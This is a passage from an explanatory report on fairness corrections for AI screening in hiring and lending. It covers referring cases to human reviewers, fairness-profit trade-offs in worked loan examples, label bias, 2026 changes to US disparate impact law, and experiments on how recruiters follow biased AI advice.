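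Venugopal's remedy is a rule for choosing how the model responds. The model answers directly if the facts allow only one answer. If nobody has supplied a criterion, it asks for one. If several criteria are plausible, it answers conditionally, such as "A if the award is for merit, B if it is for need". If the user needs a decision now, it recommends someone and states its assumption. The last three cases overlap, so a developer would have to decide which takes priority. For shortlisting, asking first looks best, because a recruiter's answer to one question about whether experience outweighs a missing certificate applies to all two hundred applicants.

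Passing individual cases to a person takes more work, which is most simply measured by counting the cases left to people. Venugopal gives no measurements, but Castleman's test allows a rough estimate. On software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B picked the better candidate about as often as Llama 3.1 8B but abstained more. In every 100 pairs, the extra abstentions would leave the recruiter 14 more pairs to read but avoid 12 wrong choices, which is worthwhile if each pair takes a few minutes.

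More generally, passing on a case is worthwhile when

(model's chance of error − person's chance of error) × harm of an error > cost of the review

If an error does $500 of harm and a review costs $10, the review is worth its cost once the reviewer is two percentage points more reliable than the model. This calculation fails if the reviewer only glances at the case, like the ICO's manager with the red applicants. It also fails if reviews are error-free in theory but the backlog of cases grows until nobody reads them.

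An employer should count how many applications from each group the model refers to a human reader. Suppose a model treats any mention of maternity leave as sensitive and refers 12 of 80 women's applications (15%) but only 6 of 120 men's (5%). If the recruiter reads these after most of the interview slots are filled, the delay reduces the chance of an interview for a larger share of women than men. Testing only the model's recommendations would not reveal this.

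The table lists what to watch for with each correction.

| Correction | Benefit found | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Discrimination score down to about 0.15 (Tamkin and colleagues); one denial gap cut from 12.0 to 5.6 points (Agarwal and colleagues) | Vaguer reasons; relevant differences overlooked | The gap returns when someone edits the prompt |
| Votes weighted by fairness of reasoning | False-positive gap down 25–75% (Hall and colleagues) | 32 lines of reasoning per case | Decisions differ by group but the reasoning never mentions it |
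| Editing internal activity | Hiring gaps below 2.5 points (Karvonen and Marks) | 0.1 to 3.7 points on MMLU; needs access to the model's internals | Errors where sex or race matters; new gaps for other groups |
| Retraining | Accuracy of 68.6% with an average gap of 0.021, when combined with case notes (Lee and colleagues) | Possible general forgetting | Unrelated skills decline; errors rise for the smaller group |
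| Asking or passing the case on | Fewer wrong choices and no hidden criterion | Staff time and delay | Abstentions when one candidate is clearly better, or more often for one group |

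## Calculating how much utility a gain in fairness costs

An employer that tests several corrections can measure the utility of the decisions each one produces and how unequal they are. It can drop any correction that is worse than another on both measures. If it could compare every possible decision rule this way, the remaining rules would form the Pareto frontier, where raising either fairness or utility means lowering the other. An employer whose rule falls short of the frontier can still improve one without reducing the other.

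### A loan example

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Strong applicants repay with probability 0.9 and weak ones with probability 0.6. Group A has 60 strong and 40 weak applicants, and group B has 30 strong and 70 weak. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default loses the lender 4, so the expected value of a loan is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for a strong applicant and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for a weak one. The lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8.

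| Rule | Approved in A / B | Approval gap | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend only to strong applicants | 60 / 30 | 30 points | 45 |
| Also approve 30 weak applicants in B | 60 / 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Refuse 30 of the strong applicants in A | 30 / 30 | 0 | 30 |

The cheapest way for the lender to close the gap is to reject 30 people in group A who would probably have repaid. This helps nobody in group B, where the same 30 people still get loans. It costs the lender 0.5 in profit for each point off the gap, while approving weak applicants in group B costs 1. The frontier is therefore a straight line from a profit of 45 with a 30-point gap to a profit of 30 with no gap. Approving weak applicants in group B is off the frontier, so a lender that looked only at profit and the gap would never do it.

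Equality costs more if the lender has a fixed number of loans to give, as a recruiter has a fixed number of interviews. With 90 loans, each group must get 45, so 15 weak applicants in B replace 15 strong ones in A. Each swap lowers profit by 1.5, so total profit falls from 45 to 22.5.

### Why the best rules use a different cut-off for each group

Wilms and Heitz proved that the rules on the frontier have a simple form, and the reasoning is easiest to follow for approval rates. Suppose a lender approves someone in group A with a 60% chance of repaying and refuses someone else in group A with a 90% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the group's approval rate, and therefore the gap between the groups, unchanged, but earns the lender 1.5 more. A rule that can be improved by such a swap cannot be on the frontier. No such swap remains only when everybody approved in group A is at least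 as likely to repay as everybody refused in that group, which means the rule applies a cut-off to the chance of repaying. The same is true in group B, but the two cut-offs need not be equal.

With the same information about applicants, a lender cannot beat the frontier by retraining a model, changing its data or adjusting its finished scores, because these are all ways of arriving at a decision rule. Wilms and Heitz compared their frontier with one from a published training method on US census data about income, and theirs was better throughout.

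The proof assumes a yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no outcome, and that each combination of the two is worth the same to everyone in a group. It also assumes only one measure of fairness, so it doesn't cover a lender that wants both equal approval rates and equal true positive rates.

The most demanding assumption is that the lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying. The lender can locate the frontier by knowing only how those chances are distributed in each group, but to reach it, the lender needs a good estimate for every person. Small errors can change which way of achieving equality leaves more profit. If weak applicants actually repay 75% of the time, each loan to them loses only 0.25, and approving 30 of them in group B leaves a profit of 37.5, compared with 30 from refusing strong applicants in group A. Approving weak applicants becomes the more profitable option once their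 true repayment rate passes 70%.

### What the loan is worth to the applicants

So far the example has counted only approvals, which treats every loan as equally good for the borrower. Wilms and Heitz instead base their fairness score on the decision subjects' own utility. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower and a default is worth −1. A loan is then worth 0.8 on average to a strong applicant and 0.2 to a weak one.

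| Rule | Lender's profit | Total benefit to group A | Total benefit to group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend only to strong applicants | 45 | 48 | 24 |
| Also approve 30 weak applicants in B | 15 | 48 | 30 |
| Refuse 30 of the strong applicants in A | 30 | 24 | 24 |

If fairness means the smallest difference in benefit, refusing strong applicants in A still looks best. But the framework also allows a Rawlsian score, which counts only the benefit to the worst-off group. The refusals don't improve that score, because group B's benefit stays at 24, and they reduce profit by 15. Approving weak applicants in B raises the score from 24 to 30.

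That improvement costs the lender 5 units of profit for each unit of benefit. If the two scales are comparable, the lender could do more for those 30 people by giving them the money. The improvement also depends on how much a default hurts the borrower. If a default harms the borrower by 2 units, perhaps because they lose a car they need for work, a loan is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to a weak applicant. Approving 30 more people in group B would then equalise the approval rates but leave the group worse off. Lending only to strong applicants would be best for both the lender and group B.

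### When the best rule prefers less likely successes

Counting benefits in this way can produce rules that hardly anyone would defend. Wilms and Heitz simulated a decision like prescribing a drug that helps sick patients but harms healthy ones. Treating a sick patient is worth 1 to the decision maker and 1 to the patient. Treating a healthy patient is worth -0.5 to the decision maker and -1 to the patient. The fairness score is the difference in average benefit between two groups. The disease is more common in one group, so that group gains more from the drug.

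A clinic can shrink that difference by treating fewer people in the group that gains more. Refusing a patient with a 90% chance of being sick lowers the clinic's utility by 0.85 and the group's benefit by 0.8. To lower the benefit by the same amount with patients who have a 60% chance, the clinic would have to refuse four of them, which would lower its utility by 1.6. The clinic therefore loses the least utility if it equalises the groups by refusing the patients who most need the drug.

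In the simulation, rules of this kind made up most of the frontier, including all of it where the gap in average benefit was below 0.18. At about that gap, the best rule treated everyone in the better-off group, including patients whom the drug would probably harm, because harming them also lowers the group's average.

This problem comes from the fairness score. Scoring only the worse-off group's benefit would remove any reason to harm the other group. For scores based on average benefit, the problem can arise only when a positive decision helps some people and harms others, so it is more likely in medicine or lending than in shortlisting. Wilms and Heitz warn that a model trained to optimise both goals may adopt such a rule without anyone noticing. A developer should therefore check who gains and who loses within each group, as well as the gap between groups. Baumann (2025) likewise reports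 in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that some constraints meant to increase fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

### A lender with no trade-off yet

Suppose another lender has the same 200 applicants but is worse at telling strong ones from weak ones. It approves 50 strong and 10 weak applicants in group A, and 20 strong and 10 weak in group B. Its approval gap is also 30 points, but its profit is only 70 × 0.5 − 20 = 15.

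Refusing the ten weak applicants in group A would by itself raise this lender's profit to 25 and cut the gap to 20 points. With good enough screening, it could earn 30 with no gap. If it told a regulator that equality would cost it money, it would be describing a trade-off that does not yet apply to it, because it can still raise profit and narrow the gap together.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a general version of this point. When two groups have different base rates, a rule with no gap and no loss of utility always exists unless the firm's utility is already above a certain threshold. In the loan example, about 78 people in group A and 69 in group B will repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people and earn 147, with a gap of 9 points. Refusing nine of them in group A would close the gap and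 leave 138. As a share of the maximum, the threshold is

1 − (size of group A / everyone who repays) × (difference in base rates) = 1 − (100/147) × 0.09 ≈ 0.94

Real lenders seldom get that close to perfection, so Laufer and colleagues conclude that a firm can rarely defend a gap as mathematically unavoidable.

They are right about that argument, but the theorem is less help to the careful lender, which earns 45. A rule that earns at least 45 with no gap exists, because somebody who already knew who would repay could write it. The lender knows only which applicants are strong and which are weak, so the most it can earn without a gap is 30. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that such alternatives are not always available or easy to find. For most firms, the limit that matters is what they know about applicants.

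### Does fairness cost much in practice?

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani argued in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) that making a model fairer often reduces its utility by almost nothing. They used older statistical models to study four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places. A county in Kansas offered mental health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail. San Jose, California, chose which apartment buildings to inspect. El Salvador wanted to reach the 10,000 students in its capital region who were most likely to drop out of school. The fourth case used public data from DonorsChoose, a charity through which teachers raise money for their classrooms.

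The models identified a larger share of the people in need in some groups than in others. In Kansas the true positive rate was 50% higher for white people, and among the students the disparity reached 250%. The researchers gave each group its own cut-off, chosen on earlier data to equalise the true positive rates, without changing the total number of people helped. On later data the disparities mostly disappeared. Precision, the share of those selected who had the predicted need, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

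One point is small, though in El Salvador it could still mean a hundred places on a list of 10,000. The figure is probably this small because, when a programme can help only a few people, many of those just below the cut-off are nearly as needy as those just above it, so swapping them reduces utility only slightly. In the loan example, no applicant has a chance of repaying between 60% and 90%, so every swap reduces utility much more. If the applicants were spread evenly, the lender could replace someone with an 81% chance of repaying with someone with a 79% chance, and lose 0.1 instead of 1.5.

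Rodolfa and colleagues expected fairness to reduce utility more in two situations: when a programme can serve a large share of applicants, and when the data predict outcomes much less well for one group. The second situation seems common in lending. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. The four programmes are therefore good counterexamples to the claim that fairness must greatly reduce utility, but a poor guide to how much utility a particular bank would lose. The loss depends mainly on how many people are near the cut-off and how well the data describe them.

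### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these calculations take the recorded outcomes as the truth, but sometimes they aren't. Baumann describes a widely used American algorithm that was meant to find patients with great medical needs. It used the cost of their care as a stand-in for need, and as a result it favoured white patients over Black patients. Correcting it to rank patients by need would have made it less accurate at predicting cost, even though its advice would have improved. This problem is called label bias, because the label that a model learns to predict is wrong for one group.

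Label bias can create an apparent trade-off where none exists. Suppose weak applicants in group B actually repay 82% of the time, but the records show 60% because the lender's staff write off their late payments sooner. At the true rate, each loan to them earns 0.1 on average. Approving 30 of them would close the gap and raise profit from 45 to 48, but the lender would calculate from its records that doing so costs 30.

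Such a mistake can last for years because a lender sees repayment only for the people it approves. Laufer and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, and employers face it too with the applicants they reject. The lender could check its records by approving some weak applicants at random, but ten loans would be too few. It would expect about six repayments if the records were right and eight if they were wrong, and chance could easily produce that difference. A hundred loans would be enough to tell, but would lose about 100 if the records were right, which is more than twice the lender's profit.

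Easier checks may come first, such as whether staff record defaults the same way for both groups. Without such evidence, label bias is only a possibility. If the 60% figure is correct, the utility loss of 30 is real.

### Estimating the frontier from limited data

Even with unbiased records, a lender can only estimate the frontier from a sample, and a sample of 200 is small. With 100 applicants in each group, a measured gap of 30 points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If the measured gaps under two corrections differ by five points, the difference may be due to chance.

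Fallah and colleagues studied how such errors affect people when one model has to serve two groups. In their version of the problem, the planner gives group A's prediction errors a weight λ between 0 and 1, and looks for the model with the lowest total:

λ × (error for group A) + (1 − λ) × (error for group B)

Moving λ from 0 to 1 traces the frontier in the cases they focus on. A planner who cares equally about the two groups would set λ to 0.5, even if one group is much smaller.

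With limited data, the planner gets a slightly different model from the intended one. The total error may rise only a little, while one group's error rises and the other's falls. A lender who chooses equal weights can therefore end up with a model that in effect favours one group. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

How a lender should split its data budget between two groups depends on what it already knows. If it knows every applicant's characteristics and lacks only repayment records, it should collect more records from the group that counts more in its objective and whose characteristics vary more. If it doesn't know those characteristics, and what predicts repayment differs greatly between the groups, it should collect similar numbers of records from each. These results come from simple linear models, though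 Fallah and colleagues found the same mechanisms in an extension that includes logistic regression, a standard tool in credit scoring.

### The legal search for a less discriminatory alternative

Courts in the United States have long considered a question much like the one about the poor screener. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful even if no one intended to discriminate. In a lending case, someone who was refused a loan first shows that approval rates differ between, say, men and women. The lender then answers that its method serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another method that would serve the lender equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

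Suppose the lender starts looking at rent payments and finds that 20 weak applicants in group B and five in group A have an 85% chance of repaying. Each is worth 0.25, so approving all 25 raises profit from 45 to 51.25. It also halves the gap to 15 points, and the lender treats everyone with the same record alike. An applicant who could show that such records were available would have a strong argument.

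Alternatives may often exist even without new data, because developers can usually train many models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for particular people, and some of these will have smaller gaps. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such models exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that businesses should make reasonable efforts to look for them. Laufer and colleagues tried a simple search on a standard dataset, retraining a model up to 100 times on random resamples of its data and keeping the version with the smallest gap. On fresh data the gap was smaller on average, with no loss of utility. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests comparing different types of model before fine-tuning any of them, as a first step that takes even less effort.

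Finding the best alternative is harder. Laufer and colleagues prove that this search belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. They also prove that a firm with full information could efficiently get very close to the best answer, so the difficulty is a weak reason not to search.

Courts face a separate problem when they judge a model in hindsight. After a lender has used its model for a year, anybody can construct a rule that fits the old data perfectly and has no gap among the year's applicants. An absurd example is a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone who has applied since. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court should reasonably expect to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller gap. This definition leaves room for judgment, but one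 based only on past figures would make almost every lender liable.

The federal government largely abandoned the disparate impact doctrine in 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule declaring that the main federal fair lending law does not recognise disparate impact, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains. The rule took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The old regulation had allowed a practice with unequal effects only if no method with less unequal effects could reasonably serve the business need as well. The Federal Trade Commission then also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

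Hiring law is moving the same way. A Justice Department opinion limits liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). An employer would only have to show that its practice was rational or helpful. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing its disparate impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

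A lender would still be unwise to stop looking for alternatives. The NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that people can still bring such claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community organisations sued in October to overturn the lending rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A disparate impact case is also on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. Looking for alternatives also sometimes leads a lender to a more profitable decision rule.

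### Why the best rule may be illegal

The rules on the frontier use a different cut-off for each group, which American employers may not do. Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids them to "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). A language model's score for a résumé could plausibly count as such a test. In lending, Fallah and colleagues note that people commonly read the law as ruling out different models for different groups. The CFPB's rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race or sex as a criterion in special programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit.

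Having to use the same rule for everyone can make equality far more expensive. Suppose the lender approves a share s of strong applicants and a share w of weak ones, the same in both groups. Then

gap = 30 × (s − w) points

profit = 45s − 110w

The gap closes only when s equals w. But approving everyone at the same rate loses money, so a lender can close the gap without a loss only by lending to nobody. Halving the gap to 15 points means refusing half of all strong applicants, which leaves 22.5, compared with 37.5 for the same reduction with separate cut-offs. This is why better information, such as the rent records, is valuable to a lender that must treat the groups alike.

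Removing the protected attribute from the data doesn't guarantee that a model applies the same cut-off to every group. In the test on census data, the published training method was not given the attribute. But as it was set to produce smaller gaps, it began to apply a lower cut-off to one group and a higher one to the other, presumably because other facts about each person revealed their group. A firm that trains a model to reduce a gap may therefore be using group-specific cut-offs without intending to. Wilms and Heitz leave open whether the law should treat this as discrimination.

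### What is harder with language models

The frontier assumes a fixed set of facts about each applicant, but a language model reads whatever people write. One applicant may mention ten years of punctual rent payments, while another with the same history doesn't think to. The model's instructions can also change, and the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks suggest treating every edited prompt as a new decision rule.

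The models also don't supply the probabilities that the method needs. A lender can ask how likely an applicant is to repay and get the answer "85%", but nothing guarantees that 85% of such applicants will repay. Some developers let users see how likely the model was to answer "yes", but this is only the probability of the model's next word, and it can be high even when the answer is wrong.

Errors in these figures can have the same effect as using a different cut-off for each group, without the lender knowing. Suppose a model estimates an 85% chance of repayment both for people in group A who actually repay 75% of the time and for people in group B who repay 88% of the time. A lender that approves everyone above 80% would lose an average of 0.25 on each of these loans in group A and earn an average of 0.4 on each in group B. It would appear to apply one standard while accepting riskier borrowers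 from group A. To find this out, it would have to compare the scores with actual repayments in each group, but it has repayment data only for people it approved.

Utility is also hard to calculate because language models often give advice in prose instead of a yes or no. The value of advice such as "A solid applicant, though some lenders may worry about the short credit history" depends on what the loan officer does after reading it, and two officers may do different things.

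A lender can still compare the versions it has tested. The figures below are invented, and each prompt was tested on the same cases.

| Prompt | Approval gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 points | 41 |
| 2 | 15 points | 38 |
| 3 | 17 points | 33 |
| 4 | 4 points | 24 |

Prompt 3 is worse than prompt 2 on both fairness and profit, so the lender can discard it. Moving from prompt 1 to prompt 2 narrows the gap by 13 points and reduces profit by 3 units, which many lenders would accept. Moving from prompt 2 to prompt 4 narrows the gap by another 11 points but reduces profit by a further 14 units. The lender should then repeat the comparison on new cases, because the prompt that does best on one set of applicants may have done so by chance. A prompt the lender hasn't tried might also do better than all four.

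## Testing the model together with the people who use it

The prompt that does best on a lender's test cases may not lead to the best loans, because a loan officer decides what to do with the model's advice. In hiring, suppose a corrected model recommends 40 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women for interview. If the recruiter rejects two of those men and eight of those women, she interviews 38 men and 32 women, which reopens the gap that the correction had closed. The gap would stay closed if she followed every recommendation, and the correction would have no effect if she ignored them all.

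People sometimes undo a fairness correction. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, describe an earlier study in which people chose from candidate lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced bias in some professions, but not in others where people had strong preferences.

### Hiding sex from the model but not from the recruiter

If an employer keeps sex out of a model and applies its scores directly, two applicants who differ only in sex are treated the same. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) uses an economic model to show how they can be treated differently when the scores go to a person who knows each applicant's sex and has beliefs about it.

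In an example with invented numbers, a recruiter estimates how applicants with similar résumés would score on a skills test. Men average 71 and women 69, but she believes the figures are 75 and 65. The employer has past results for 100 men and 100 women. It can give her either the combined average of 70 or the average for the applicant's sex.

The combined average gives her no reason to change her mind, because her own two figures also average 70. The separate averages contradict her beliefs, and she moves towards them:

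her new estimate = w × average for that sex + (1 − w) × her old belief

w = mτ² / (mτ² + σ²)

Here m is the number of past results behind each average, σ is how widely individual results vary, and τ is how unsure she was of her belief. With m = 100, σ = 10 and τ = 2, w is 400/500, or 0.8.

| Advice | Gap if the employer applies it directly | Recruiter's estimates for men / women | Gap in her estimates |
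|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75 / 65 | 10 |
| Combined average | 0 | 75 / 65 | 10 |
| Separate averages | 2 | 71.8 / 68.2 | 3.6 |

An employer that applied the advice directly would have to choose between the smaller gap and the more accurate estimates. This recruiter does not have to choose, because the separate averages cut her error for each sex from 4 points to 0.8 and also narrow the gap. Gillis and colleagues prove that the same reversal happens more generally when there is plenty of past data and the person exaggerates a real difference but is willing to learn.

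Those conditions are hard to meet. A recruiter who prefers men won't change her mind because of an average. If prejudiced managers produced the past results, separate averages for men and women would confirm her prejudice. Advice that quotes averages by sex could also get an employer into legal trouble. A simpler option may be to hide the applicant's sex from the recruiter as well as the model. Otherwise, the recruiter can still infer it from the applicant's name, even if a correction has removed all trace of sex from the model's internal activity. The Danish job portal Jobindex, which Kaya and Bogers studied, masks names, photos and dates of birth.

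Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people made 14,248 guesses about how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score from earlier test-takers. Some saw an average for men and women combined, while others saw an average for the test-taker's own sex only. Women had scored higher, but participants who saw combined averages rated men higher. This difference disappeared among participants who saw separate averages.

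The explanation differed from the one in the economic model. The researchers had weighted the guesses to match the real mix of test-takers, among whom fewer women had degrees. When they compared men and women of similar age and education, participants with the combined average rated the sexes about equally. The separate averages led participants to rate women higher, which was closer to the truth but widened the gap between similar men and women. Participants had apparently misjudged how education relates to maths scores for each sex, and did not believe that women were worse in general. The researchers call the results preliminary. They are good evidence that the same advice can have unexpected effects once people use it, but weaker evidence that biased beliefs are the reason.

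### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

Most employers that screen with AI say they keep a person in the process. In a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Wilson and colleagues tested whether human reviewers resist biased AI recommendations.

The researchers recruited 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant saw five résumés at a time and had four minutes to pick three. Two were from white men and two from equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to favour one group over the other. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. For "moderate" bias, they copied the rate at which three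 real models favoured white candidates, or reversed it. The results below are for the high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | Probability that a participant picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
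| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly, in both directions, and resisted severe bias only slightly. Those who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to a considerable extent. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

People may also find some biases easier to notice than others. Among participants who said the AI's advice was unimportant, severe bias in line with racial stereotypes moved choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but severe bias against the stereotypes moved them by 49. This analysis was exploratory, but if it holds up, a recruiter on guard against a model that favours white men could easily miss an overcorrected one that disfavours them.

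Taking an implicit association test first seemed to help participants a little. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, here between race and status. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which is too strong. None of the direct comparisons between conditions was statistically significant, and for Asian candidates the shift came from choosing them less often for low-status jobs. Wilson and colleagues also did not show that the test made people follow the AI any less.

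The experiment probably overstates how far a recruiter would follow a bad recommendation. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and people defer most easily when candidates are tied. Participants also picked the unqualified man in 15% of trials, which the researchers excluded. The AI never recommended him, which suggests that some participants were hardly reading. Since participants chose evenly without AI, the study can't show whether a fair model would improve the decisions of biased people.

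Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice equally often in both cases. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission. So correcting the model helped somewhat, even though participants either didn't notice which version they had or didn't care.

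It is less clear how much attention the professionals paid to either version. Gaudeul and colleagues report that they followed the advice in 55% of cases, while the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in an earlier summary that they largely ignored it. Both could be true, because the decisions of someone who never reads the recommendations will still match them much of the time.

### Recruiters at work

Kaya and Bogers provide rare evidence from real recruiting at Jobindex, where recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The study covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months, for which recruiters contacted about 1.3 million candidates. The recruiters' own lists were fairer with respect to sex than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked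 at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

This result is more hopeful than that of Wilson and colleagues, and the working conditions may explain some of the difference. The Danish recruiters could add anyone they liked, had no four-minute limit and could not see the candidates' sex. But they also chose when to skip the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. They may therefore have used the AI for vacancies where a balanced list was easier to produce. Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired, so the data offer little evidence about whether the fairer lists were also better.

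### Showing people the model's bias

If people adopt a model's bias because they don't notice it, an obvious remedy is to show it to them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a parole exercise. In it, 48 Americans without legal expertise granted or denied parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers had altered the profiles so that reoffending was equally common in each group. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of how racially biased the AI was and in which direction.

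| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap in parole denials by race | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The first row of the table gives reason to doubt that the chart made decisions much fairer without affecting accuracy, as it first appears. A person who decides eight cases judges four Black and four white candidates, so one extra mistake changes the gap in accuracy between the two groups by 25 points. By chance alone, someone who was right 60% of the time regardless of race would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over sixteen and 14 over thirty-two. The reported gaps are close to these figures. Daish and colleagues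 say that a simulation they ran beforehand had ruled out this problem, but it is hard to see how. Giving everyone the same number of cases in each condition would have avoided it.

They also found that the chart made decisions to deny parole more reliable. With the chart, an average of 62.8% of the people each participant denied parole had reoffended, compared with 45.3% when participants decided alone. The 45.3% is oddly low, because half the candidates had reoffended and participants who were right 60% of the time should together have scored above 50% on this measure. The average may be distorted because it includes participants who denied parole to only one or two candidates, or to nobody.

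The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts, and the recommendations were right only half the time. Nobody could have become more accurate by following them, so the study can't show whether a bias chart would lead people to reject good advice. The fall in usability is easier to believe, and it matters for a tool that people must use all day.

### What changes after the first week

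Almost all these experiments lasted less than an hour, but a recruiter may use the same tool for years. She might come to trust it too much, learn when to doubt it, or get tired of its warnings. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help, and found that only 51 examined how the algorithm's effect changed as people kept using it.

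They recommend measuring four effects, which are easiest to see in an example with invented numbers. Twelve weeks into a trial, an employer compares four groups of recruiters:

| Recruiters in week 12 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the tool | 70% |
| Are using it for the first time | 78% |
| Have used it since week 1 | 72% |
| Used it since week 1 and have just lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 78 − 70 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the change with regular use, 72 − 78 = −6 points. They add up to the global effect of 2 points, which is the benefit the employer gets by week 12. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. Here it is −4 points, which suggests that the recruiters' own judgment has got worse. A one-day experiment would have found only the 8-point gain.

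The same comparisons work for the gap between groups. A corrected model might narrow the gap in the first week. That benefit could then fade if recruiters stop reading the advice, or grow as they learn to trust the model.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. A simpler trial that switches the tool on or off at random for each case can give misleading results, because habits carry over into later cases. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, and regular use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. If they see its advice in only half the cases, they form the habit half as strongly, and a long trial underestimates the benefit by about 6 percentage points.

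Few employers have enough recruiters for the full design, which needs at least six groups to cover just three periods. A smaller firm could randomly assign recruiters to work with or without the tool, compare the first weeks with the last, and then take the tool away from a few who had it. If recruiters in one office talk to each other about the tool, everyone in that office should get the same version. The formal results assume a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision, so they don't strictly cover a language model that writes paragraphs and adapts to its user.

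### A minimum trial

To find out what a correction does in practice, an employer needs at least three groups of recruiters: one working alone, one using the original model and one using the corrected model. The employer needs the first group to tell whether either model helps, and the second to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of having a model at all.

The cases should have known answers, such as the constructed résumés from Castleman's test. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to establish that an AI has unduly influenced someone when the right outcome is itself in dispute. Recruiters should be assigned to the groups at random, and each should decide the same number of cases. The results might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

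| | Alone | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | – | 80% | 80% |
| Model's own gap in finding able men and women | – | 10 points | 2 points |
| Correct decisions by recruiters | 70% | 76% | 73% |
| Recruiters' gap in finding able men and women | 8 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| Minutes per application | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Overrides when the model is right | – | 10% | 15% |
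| Overrides when the model is wrong | – | 20% | 25% |

Tested alone, the corrected model looks like a free improvement, with the same accuracy and almost no gap. With recruiters, it narrows the gap by only three points compared with the original, and correct decisions fall by three points. The override rates explain the fall. For yes-or-no decisions,

correct decisions = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × s

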